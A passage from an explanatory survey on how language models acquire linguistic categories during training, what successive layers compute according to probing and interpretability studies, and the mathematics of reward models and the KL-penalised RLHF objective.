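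He and colleagues then trained probes to detect 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from the output vectors of Pythia-160M. They scored each probe by averaging its accuracy on members and non-members, so guessing gives 0.5. The median score was 0.499 before training and 0.874 at the end. The probes could detect all 35 categories by step 1,000, and 33 of the categories improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. A probe given only facts such as each token's frequency and length did well on some categories early, but probes on the output vectors had a higher median score from step 512. The early rise stayed the same when the researchers never tested a probe on a variant of a word it was trained on, such as "Dog" after "dog".

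Broad categories of meaning are therefore present in Pythia's output vectors before 1% of training is over. This fits the theory but doesn't fully test it, because the 35 categories are all broad. We would also need to know when the vectors begin to separate birds from fish, and owls from robins.

### Verb classes before individual verbs

In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) directly compared learning at two levels, individual verbs and classes of verbs. English speakers expect a recipient, such as "public" or "family", after "gave it to the", and a place, such as "airport", after "went to the". A model could learn this difference for all verbs of giving and all verbs of motion together, or learn about each verb separately and form the classes later. Linguists have proposed both routes for children.

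The researchers used checkpoints of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, from a run of 400,000 steps. They collected sentences with 35 verbs of the first kind and 36 of the second, along with two smaller classes whose verbs take "with". For each verb, they averaged the model's next-token probabilities over its sentences. They then compared pairs of verbs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x A(x)\ln\frac{A(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x B(x)\ln\frac{B(x)}{M(x)},$$

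where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average. It is zero if the model predicts exactly the same continuations after both verbs. If one verb gives "public" 0.8 and "airport" 0.2 and the other gives the reverse, the divergence is 0.19, out of a maximum of 0.69.

Verbs of giving and verbs of motion began to differ from each other 50 steps before verbs within either class did. For the two smaller classes, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Verbs within a class never diverged first. The difference between the giving and motion classes peaked around step 3,000, while verbs in the same class kept growing apart until the end of training.

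A lead of 50 steps is small and could come from the way it was measured. The test used to detect the classes is based on ranks, so it can pick up consistent differences too small to move an average visibly. The comparison with a simple counting model, which represents each verb by how often other words occur near it, is more convincing. With little text, the counting model's representations of verbs of giving differed a lot from one another, and the classes separated only after more text had made those representations more similar. GPT-2 therefore doesn't behave like a learner that only counts nearby words. A learner that stored examples but generalised between similar verbs might be harder to rule out.

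However, the most general pattern did not always come first. A noun should follow "with" in "The person thinks that Optimus spoke with", but not in "The person that Optimus spoke with", where the object of "with" has already appeared at the start. GPT-2 began to distinguish these constructions around step 950 for verbs like "speak", but only around step 1,900 for verbs like "give". It learned the rule one class of verbs at a time, so it started with a rule broader than a single verb but narrower than the whole language.

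### An artificial grammar with three levels

*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses an artificial language with neat levels, because natural sentences don't have them. Its core strings have one word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. Each category has 40 words. Q divides into two halves of 20 words, and each half divides into two quarters of 10. The N word and the P word each determine which half the Q word comes from, but only the P word determines which quarter.

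The researchers trained 100 tiny transformers on this language and recorded how much probability they gave to the right category, half and quarter of Q. Since the quarter lies inside the half and the half inside the category, the category always gets at least as much probability as the half, and the half at least as much as the quarter, whatever the model has learned. The evidence for which it learned first is therefore in the gaps between the three curves. If the model gave the same probability to every word in the smallest group it had learned, the values would be as follows.

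| What the model has learned | All of Q | Right half | Right quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that Q comes next | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Which half | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Which quarter | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average curves rose in sequence. A model that learned the quarters directly would skip the first two rows, and the three values would rise to 1 together. At 15,000 steps, an example model ranked all 40 Q words at the top with the quarters mixed together. It gave some words that had never followed the string in training a higher probability than words that had. In a separate model, the vectors for P and Q words formed the two broad categories by step 24,000, the halves by 69,000 and the quarters by 134,000. The curves also rose in this order when the researchers rearranged the first three categories.

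These results agree with the linear theory, because the broader distinctions have more support in the strings. Every string contains a Q word, and two earlier words indicate the half while only one indicates the quarter. But the models had one layer and represented each word with only four numbers, and every word in a category was equally common. The experiment confirms the order under these favourable conditions but does not show how often real text meets them.

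### Sounds, words and sentences

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, asked when models come to represent units of different sizes. They trained linear probes to transform representations so that the distances between them match distances from linguistics. For two vowels, the distance is the number of articulatory features, such as tongue position, on which they differ. For two nouns, it is the number of links between them in WordNet, and for two words in a sentence, it is the number of links between them in the grammatical tree.

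The researchers mainly studied Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech model with 94 million weights that learns by predicting masked parts of recordings. It learned speech sounds first, then a weak version of noun meaning, then sentence structure. Each stage needed roughly ten times as much input as the one before. To learn the sounds, the model needed about a billion words of speech, counting repetitions, while a child hears about 10 million in the first year.

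The final correlation with the linguistic distances was about 0.75 for both sounds and sentence structure, but only 0.10 for nouns. Models of the same size trained on music or environmental sounds reached 0.07 for nouns, so the 0.10 probably comes largely from how words sound. "Dog" and "hunting dog", for example, are close in WordNet and also share a word. Text models represented nouns better, with correlations of 0.29 for Pythia-1.4B and about 0.41 for Llama 2 13B.

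Orhan and colleagues also tested the prediction by Saxe and colleagues that broad categories emerge before narrow ones, and did not find this order. The size of a WordNet category did not predict when it emerged, and primates, rodents, marsupials and carnivores did not separate from one another before dogs separated from cats.

This is the only direct test of the WordNet order among these studies, and its result counts against the simple prediction that broad categories always come first. It counts much less against the underlying theory, for two reasons. The researchers appear to have run the test on the speech model, where noun meaning is barely present. They also measured breadth by the number of words in a category, whereas in the theory the order depends on the strength of a distinction, which also reflects how often the text mentions its members. It would be more informative to repeat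 the test on checkpoints of a text model and estimate each distinction's strength.

### Specific to general, or general to specific?

Some of these studies describe learning as a move towards generality and others as a move away from it. Most of this disagreement comes from using "general" to mean different things.

| Study | Earlier | Later | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and Manning | Classes of verb | Individual verbs | How many words a category covers |
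| Wang and colleagues | All of Q | A quarter of Q | How many words a category covers |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Word pieces | Classes of noun | Whether spelling or meaning unites the words |
| Li and colleagues | Short sequences | Answers that need more context | How much context a prediction uses |
| Orhan and colleagues | Speech sounds | Sentence structure | How large the unit is |

In the first two rows, the categories are nested, and the model learns the broader one first. The last three rows concern how much the model has to combine. A word piece is present in a single input vector, but to recognise "students" and "bloggers" as plural nouns for people, the model must give different tokens a common representation. A model can therefore learn that "-ists" usually takes a plural verb, later generalise to a wider class of plural nouns, and later still learn finer distinctions, such as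 how capitalists differ from pharmacists.

Both trends are compatible with models learning strong and simple regularities first. A spelling pattern that recurs in thousands of words lowers the loss a good deal and takes little computation to use. A broad class of nouns also lowers it a good deal but takes more computation. The linear theory covers only the strength of a pattern, so it would need some measure of this computation to predict how the two trends fit together.

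The rest of the disagreement is about results. Jian and Manning found that GPT-2 learned a separate rule about relative clauses for each class of verb, so the broadest version of the rule did not come first, even within one kind of grammatical knowledge. They also found that different constructions emerged one after another, whereas Evanson and colleagues (2023) had found a similar order but gradual learning in parallel. One study measured predicted nouns and the other measured subject–verb agreement, so part of this difference may again come from method.

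### Sudden changes

The best-known sudden change in language-model training is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Mira Oakes" and later "Mira" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Mira" and makes "Oakes" more probable. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the previous token to each token's vector. Together, the two heads can continue names the model has never seen, so this ability can't come from memorised word pairs. Olsson and colleagues described the change in 2022, and He and colleagues place it roughly 1% to 2% of the way through training in large models.

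Other jumps could come from how performance is measured. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that accuracy scores can make gradual progress look abrupt. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. As the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of a correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Accuracy can jump even more sharply when the model chooses between "is" and "are". If its preference for the right verb moves from just under half to just over half in every test sentence, accuracy goes from 0 to 100%.

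Jian and Manning chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence partly to avoid this problem, because it has no threshold. They still found that the divergence for each construction stayed near zero for a while and then rose distinctly, and the rises came in the same order in three training runs. But this measure would make even steady growth look flat at first, because it increases faster than the difference between verbs. With two possible continuations, a difference of 2 percentage points gives a divergence of 0.0002, while a difference of 20 points, ten times as large, gives 0.02, which is a hundred times as large. The evidence is therefore stronger for the order of the rises than for their abruptness.

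A steep rise can also reflect a real change in the model. In the linear theory, for example, a mode's growth is S-shaped even though the measure has no threshold.

He and colleagues identified another source of error. A model's answer depends on its last representation and on the output matrix that turns this representation into logits, and training is still changing that matrix too. By step 512, a probe could read almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's representations whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Substituting the output matrix from any other intermediate checkpoint did not help. A score based on outputs would therefore date this knowledge too late, even if the score had no threshold.

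One experiment tested the influence of the output matrix by varying how fast it learned in small models with 31 million weights. The matrix's features typically peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the usual learning rate, at step 64 with the usual rate, and at step 32 with four times the usual rate. The faster the matrix learned, the sooner the model's answers caught up with what a probe could read. Early in training, the run with the highest rate had a much lower loss than the others, but the final losses were almost the same. Each setting had only one run. The effect may also be smaller in larger models, because the output matrix accounts for about 42% of the weights in these small models but only about 10% in Pythia-1B.

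The lag could affect Jian and Manning's result because they measured next-token probabilities. If the output vectors separate broad classes of nouns before individual nouns, the model's predictions could distinguish classes of verbs first even if its inner layers already distinguished individual verbs. Researchers could test this by probing those layers at the same checkpoints.

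## What successive layers contribute

Within a single checkpoint, the representation of a text changes from one layer to the next. Through the first part of a language model, features mostly progress from simple to abstract, as is commonly said, but the last layers don't follow this pattern.

### From edges and faces to grammar

The idea that successive layers detect increasingly abstract features comes from networks that classify images. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) explains that units close to the input detect simple features such as edges, while units in deeper layers detect more abstract ones such as faces. The visual cortex of primates shows a similar progression.

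Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for a comparable order in BERT, a Google model that learned by filling in missing words. They trained probes for tasks that older language software carried out one after another. On average, the regions of BERT responsible for these tasks followed the same order: parts of speech, sentence structure, names, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. In individual sentences, however, BERT often revised an early classification when later layers had information that resolved an ambiguity.

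### Why abstraction peaks before the end

To predict the next token, a model has to turn its last vector into scores for particular tokens. Suppose it reads an English sentence and its French translation, and both continue with the word for "bird". The middle layers can represent both texts the same way, but the last layer has to favour "bird" after one and "oiseau" after the other. Any representation that the two languages share must therefore become language-specific again before the output.

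Several measurements fit this reasoning. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared layers on 32 tasks that use a model's representation as a summary of a text. Middle layers often did better than the last one, and *Superior Molecular Representations from Intermediate Encoder Layers* (2025) puts the improvement at up to 16%. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes multilingual models in which the similarity between languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through the network and then declined. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that probes could read facts from middle layers well before those layers favoured the words that express them.

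If "abstract" means that a feature holds across wordings and languages, then abstraction usually peaks somewhere between the middle and three-quarters of the depth.

### Nested rules and interchangeable parts

To study why a network benefits from having many layers, Cagnetta and colleagues used the random hierarchy model, an artificial data source that works like a simple grammar. It starts from one of $n_c$ class labels and replaces it with $s$ symbols. It then replaces each of these with $s$ lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels, which gives a string of $d = s^L$ tokens. Every symbol has $m$ alternative replacements, called synonyms, and the source picks one at random each time. Two different symbols never share a replacement, so a string always determines its class. The network receives the strings and their labels but not the symbols in between.

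In a small example with two levels, class 1 becomes PQ or QR, and class 2 becomes QP or RQ. Then P becomes ab or ca, Q becomes aa or bc, and R becomes ba or cb. For instance, class 1 could become PQ and then "abbc". The rules allow 16 strings, and the table shows how many in each class begin with each pair of letters.

| First pair | Strings in class 1 | Strings in class 2 | Hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
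| ab | 2 | 0 | P |
| ca | 2 | 0 | P |
| aa | 2 | 2 | Q |
| bc | 2 | 2 | Q |
| ba | 0 | 2 | R |
| cb | 0 | 2 | R |

The pairs ab and ca have the same counts because they come from the same hidden symbol, even though they look no more alike than ab and aa. A learner can therefore use the two columns of counts to recover the groups in the last column.

Error correction does this without explicit counting. Suppose the network starts by giving each class a probability of 0.5. The first update to a pair's representation is then proportional to the pair's count in each class minus half its total count. For both ab and ca, this difference is +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2. For aa and bc it is zero for both classes, and for ba and cb it is −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 2. Synonyms receive the same updates, so they end up with the same representation. Cagnetta and colleagues derived this result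 for a simplified two-layer network that receives one pair at a time.

The next layer then has to handle only four combinations instead of 16 four-letter strings. PQ and QR belong to class 1, and QP and RQ belong to class 2. With more levels, the same step repeats, making the string $s$ times shorter each time.

To check whether trained networks work this way, the researchers exchanged synonyms in the input and compared the resulting change in each layer's representation with the difference between its representations of two unrelated strings. They used convolutional networks, whose layers combine neighbouring inputs. With enough training data, exchanging the lowest-level synonyms hardly changed the representations from the second layer on. For synonyms one level up, the same was true from the third layer on.

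### How much data depth saves

A deep network needed about $n_c m^L$ examples to learn the task. A network with only two layers needed a substantial fraction of all the strings that the rules can produce, of which there are

$$n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}.$$

With eight classes, three levels, and eight synonyms per symbol, each a pair of lower-level symbols, the deep network needs about $8 \times 8^3 = 4{,}096$ examples. The rules can produce $8 \times 8^7$ strings, or about 16.8 million. The researchers tested the shallow networks only on two levels, so the three-level comparison extrapolates from their results.

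Depth helps only if the lower levels contain some information about the answer. Cagnetta and colleagues made a version of their task in which every group of symbols was equally common in every class. Deep networks mostly stayed close to chance accuracy on this version, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. The layers could still have represented the rules, but training could not find the first groups from the error signal.

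*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves part of this account, showing that each layer of a deep convolutional network can learn stand-ins for the rules at its own level from strings and labels alone.

The hierarchy here consists of parts within wholes, since P is a piece of a class 1 string and not a kind of class 1. But the groups of synonyms are simple categories. The network forms them because their members predict the same things, much as "robin" and "owl" can get similar output vectors because they follow similar text. The random hierarchy model doesn't cover kinds nested within kinds.

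### The same idea for next-token prediction

Language models are trained without class labels. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) removed the labels and trained networks to predict the last token of each string from the others. The networks can still recognise synonyms, because synonyms have the same correlation with the last token.

This correlation depends on the lowest hidden symbol that two tokens share. Tokens from the same pair are strongly correlated, and each further level up the tree weakens the correlation by a factor of $m$. Random noise in the counts shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so each level takes $m^2$ times as much data as the one below. Setting the correlation equal to the noise gives the number of examples at which level $\ell$ becomes detectable:

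$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1 - m/v^{s-1}},$$

where $v$ is the number of different symbols at each level. The next table uses one of their settings, with $v = 32$, $m = 8$ and $s = 2$.

| Lowest shared symbol | Distance from the last token | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 | about 340 |
| Level 2 | 2 to 3 | about 22,000 |
| Level 3 | 4 to 7 | about 1.4 million |

With more data, a network can use a longer context and form deeper hidden symbols. The test loss of transformers trained on such strings fell in steps, as the theory predicts. Cagnetta and Wyart also trained transformers on Shakespeare and Wikipedia. The loss on these texts stopped improving at an amount of data that depended on the length of the context. This agrees with the theory but doesn't show that the models found hidden symbols.

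*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) finds that the data needed to learn a tree by next-token prediction grow exponentially with the number of levels. A network trained to predict its own inner representations needs on the order of $m^3$ examples, regardless of the number of levels.

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) used a five-layer transformer and a tree of five levels to test whether a trained transformer uses one layer for each level. The first layer combined pairs of tokens into their hidden symbol, and the second combined groups of four. The later layers matched the levels less closely. For example, the third layer already held part of a symbol that they expected only in the fourth.

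Researchers then measured how long features stay active as the text goes on in Gemma 2 9B, where nobody knows the hidden symbols. Features in deeper layers lasted longer, as they would if those layers represented larger units such as topics. Duration is only an indirect sign of abstraction, though, because a feature for French text could stay active for a whole document even if it depended only on common French words.

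### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Researchers have to follow a particular computation to show that one layer builds on another in a real model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a substitute for its feed-forward networks out of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time, then traced which features strengthen which others for a given prompt. The substitute is imperfect, so they checked the results by changing features in the original model.

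One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first identify the state as Texas. The trace contained both a shortcut from Dallas to Austin and a two-step path through Texas. On the two-step path, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features that promote the name of a capital to make "Austin" more probable.

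Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "capital" features almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals led it to complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on the shortcut from Dallas, this swap would not have produced the capital of California.

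### Features shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They grouped the important features, and the groups that seemed to work across languages contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified traces. The researchers then replaced one part of the computation at a time.

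| What they replaced | Where the features are | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" with "synonym" | Middle layers, at the last token | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" with "hot" | Early layers, at the word "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| One language with another | First few layers, at the last token | The answer in the new language |

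For the first two replacements, the new features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that the features are general, although "synonym" took effect only at about four times its normal strength.

A broader test compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each layer, the researchers divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, and it was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Even so, the shared features were often connected more strongly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

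These examples show that such computations exist but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successful cases. The method also holds the model's attention weights fixed, so the trace can't show that the concept of an opposite, in the example with "small", acts partly by changing where attention goes.

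### Concepts that the model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched for unspoken intermediate concepts in a more general way. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the representation would affect the final layer's representations at the same token and later ones. They averaged the resulting matrix of derivatives over a thousand prompts. If $J_l$ is this average for layer $l$ and $W$ is the output matrix, then

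$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l x_l)\big)$$

gives every token in the vocabulary a score, where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The tokens with the highest scores are those that the representation $x_l$ tends to make the model produce, now or later. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens. Leaving out $J_l$ gives the logit lens, an older method that reads an inner layer as if it were the last one.

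In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores were mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, the highest-scoring tokens often named concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, they switched to the token the model was about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may be failing to detect concepts in the early layers, but a separate experiment without the lens suggests that the representations do change after those layers. When the researchers gave the model a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, early representations followed the proportions of the mixture, while those from about 38% of the depth onward were close to one country or the other.

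When researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such replacements produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

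Replacing the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than replacing the answer did, so the model seems to use the concept before it has worked out the answer. This makes it less likely that the direction for "spider" worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". The clearest example of a sequence is Opus 4.5 computing (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the ranking at about 71% of the depth, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 in the final layers. Copying representations between prompts confirmed that the values affect the computation in this order.

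A model can also use the same direction for several purposes. The researchers replaced "France" with "China", and made similar swaps, in questions about properties such as capitals, languages and continents. The model gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

These word-like directions account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's representations. When the researchers removed the ten strongest at each token across most of the middle layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgements barely changed. Much of what a model does with text therefore doesn't depend on such concepts.

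A model can also represent a concept without using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" had ranked highly in both tasks.

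### Layers that refine a guess

Other experiments suggest that many layers mainly adjust an existing prediction. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on school mathematics problems. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, and they measured the size of that update relative to the stream. The ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers.

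Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on what the layers after it computed, though it affected the output about as much as skipping an earlier layer. When they skipped second-half layers only at earlier tokens, the predictions at later tokens hardly changed. The logit lens also gave predictions increasingly close to the final ones from about the middle of the network onwards. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token.

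The researchers found that the average depth of the important layers stayed about the same across mathematics problems of different difficulty and factual questions that needed different numbers of steps. If the model solved problems by building each step on the last, harder problems should have made more use of later layers. They also fitted linear maps from each layer of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to each layer of one with 14 billion. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers.

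Lad and colleagues found that language models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers, except near the beginning and end of the network. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little loss on a multiple-choice knowledge test, though its performance on mathematics fell.

### Building on earlier layers or refining them?

Swapping neighbours is a weaker test of composition than it may seem. If two layers add updates $u$ and $w$, the result in the normal order is

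$$x + u(x) + w\big(x + u(x)\big),$$

and in the reverse order it is $x + w(x) + u(x + w(x))$. When both updates are small compared with $x$, the two results are nearly the same. The test can therefore show that neighbouring layers depend little on each other, but a layer may still depend on one much further back. Csordás and colleagues themselves found pairs of layers that interact although they are far apart.

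Skipping a layer has a similar weakness. The model had both a shortcut and a two-step path from Dallas to Austin, so damage to one path might leave the answer unchanged. Removing layers lowers mathematics scores, which suggests that some tasks need a longer sequence of steps than a knowledge test does.

The studies disagree more directly about where composition stops. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that later steps of a calculation use later layers in Llama, but Gurnee and colleagues saw 21, 42 and 49 appear one after another well into the second half of Opus 4.5. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. The first group averaged the effects of whole layers, mainly on later tokens, while the second followed particular concepts at a single token, within a small part of the representation. Averaging could hide a sequence confined to that part. The models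 also differ in age and training. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so transformers don't necessarily use a fixed depth. Separating these explanations would require applying both methods to the same model.

The interventions on Texas and "spider" are the stronger evidence on whether composition happens at all, because changing an intermediate concept produced the answer that follows from the new one. The whole-layer tests are better evidence of how typical composition is, and they suggest that a large share of the later computation adjusts the next-token probabilities. A concept's layer is therefore a poor guide to its place in a hierarchy. "Animal" need not appear in a later layer than "bird", and both can be present in the same middle layers whether or not the model uses one to work out the other.

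## How human feedback turns comparisons into a training signal

In pretraining, the error signal comes from the actual next token. But a request such as "explain photosynthesis to a child" has many good answers, so there is no single text to predict. RLHF instead uses people's choices between answers as the training signal.

### From choices to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the modern form of this method on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. People can easily recognise a good backflip even though it's hard to write a formula for one, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

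To turn the choices into scores, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each option a score $r$, called its reward, and assumes that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The softmax from next-token prediction, applied to two answers instead of a whole vocabulary, converts their rewards into the probability that each is preferred. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same request.

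The reward model computes a reward $r$ from the request and the answer. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice, $-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $w$ marks the preferred answer and $l$ the other. If both answers start with the same reward, the loss is 0.693, and the error signal is −0.5 on the preferred answer's reward and 0.5 on the other's. If we could adjust the rewards directly, one step of size 1 would raise the gap between them to 1 and cut the loss to 0.31. With a gap of 3, the error would be only 0.05, so training concentrates on the choices the reward model predicts badly.

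Raters sometimes make mistakes. If two options' scores differ by 8 and a rater picks the lower-scored one, the plain formula gives that choice a probability of 0.0003, for a loss of 8. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time. This raises the probability to about 0.05 and lowers the loss to 3, so a single mistake has less influence.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, using a wide range of requests. They hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to each request, and trained the reward model on 33,000 requests. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they processed the pairs from each request as one item.

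Raters preferred the answers of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model had also been fine-tuned on answers the contractors wrote, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model.

### The penalised objective

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the language model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ its probability under the starting model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The reinforcement learning step aims to maximise

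$$J = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \; - \; b \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number $b$ sets the strength of this penalty.

Without the penalty, the best possible model would write only the highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even if the rewards captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty also keeps the model's text close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Further from that text, the scores are less reliable, and training can favor answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

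Suppose the starting model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The average reward is 0.5. The derivative of the average reward with respect to an answer's logit is the answer's probability times its reward minus the average, or −0.3 for A and 0.15 for both B and C. C's reward is three times as far above the average as B's, but the model writes C only a third as often, so training initially pushes both logits up equally. The penalty doesn't affect this step because its derivative is zero at the starting model.

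Real training estimates these derivatives from sampled answers. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far each update can change the probabilities.

### Deriving the optimum

We can work out where this training would end if it reached the exact maximum. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J = -b \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}}.$$

The denominators don't add up to 1. If $Z$ is their sum, dividing by it gives a proper set of probabilities,

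$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/b},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J = b \ln Z - b \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The remaining sum is the divergence from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the optimum is $\pi^*$, where each new probability is proportional to the old one times $e^{r/b}$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for agents that take many steps.

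For $b = 1$, the three answers get weights of $0.6$, $0.3 \times 2.72 = 0.82$ and $0.1 \times 7.39 = 0.74$. Dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives the probabilities in the table.

| Penalty strength | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| $b = 10$ | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| $b = 1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
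| $b = 0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| $b = 0.1$ | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 |

### The starting model as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility accounts for the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. The optimum has the same form, and Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF is best understood as Bayesian inference. The starting model is the prior, $e^{r/b}$ is the evidence, and training adjusts the weights to approximate the posterior.

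Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a rater prefers C to A are $e^2 = 7.4$, which is also the evidence for C over A when $b = 1$. The starting odds of C against A are 1 to 6, and multiplying them by 7.4 gives 1.23 to 1, as in the table. Halving $b$ squares the evidence, as if the model had received it twice. Developers choose the strength of the evidence in RLHF when they set $b$, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the data and a model of how they arose determine it. The analogy is therefore looser than it looks from the formula.

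Korbak and colleagues think it is useful in practice to separate choosing a target from reaching it, because a reward that doesn't match what people want needs a different fix from training that doesn't reach its target. They also note that reinforcement learning without the penalty degrades the text, while some methods that move a model towards a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. But they acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing settings and doesn't explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence in one set of experiments.

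An answer with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but it can make an answer very unlikely. With $b = 1$, an answer that starts at one in a billion would need a reward of about 20 to become as likely as A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would then choose A over it about once in 600 million comparisons, and no data set could establish such a gap. Training would also almost never sample the answer to score it. The formula treats every answer separately, but a network's answers share weights, so rewarding similar answers can make a rare one more likely before the model has ever written it.

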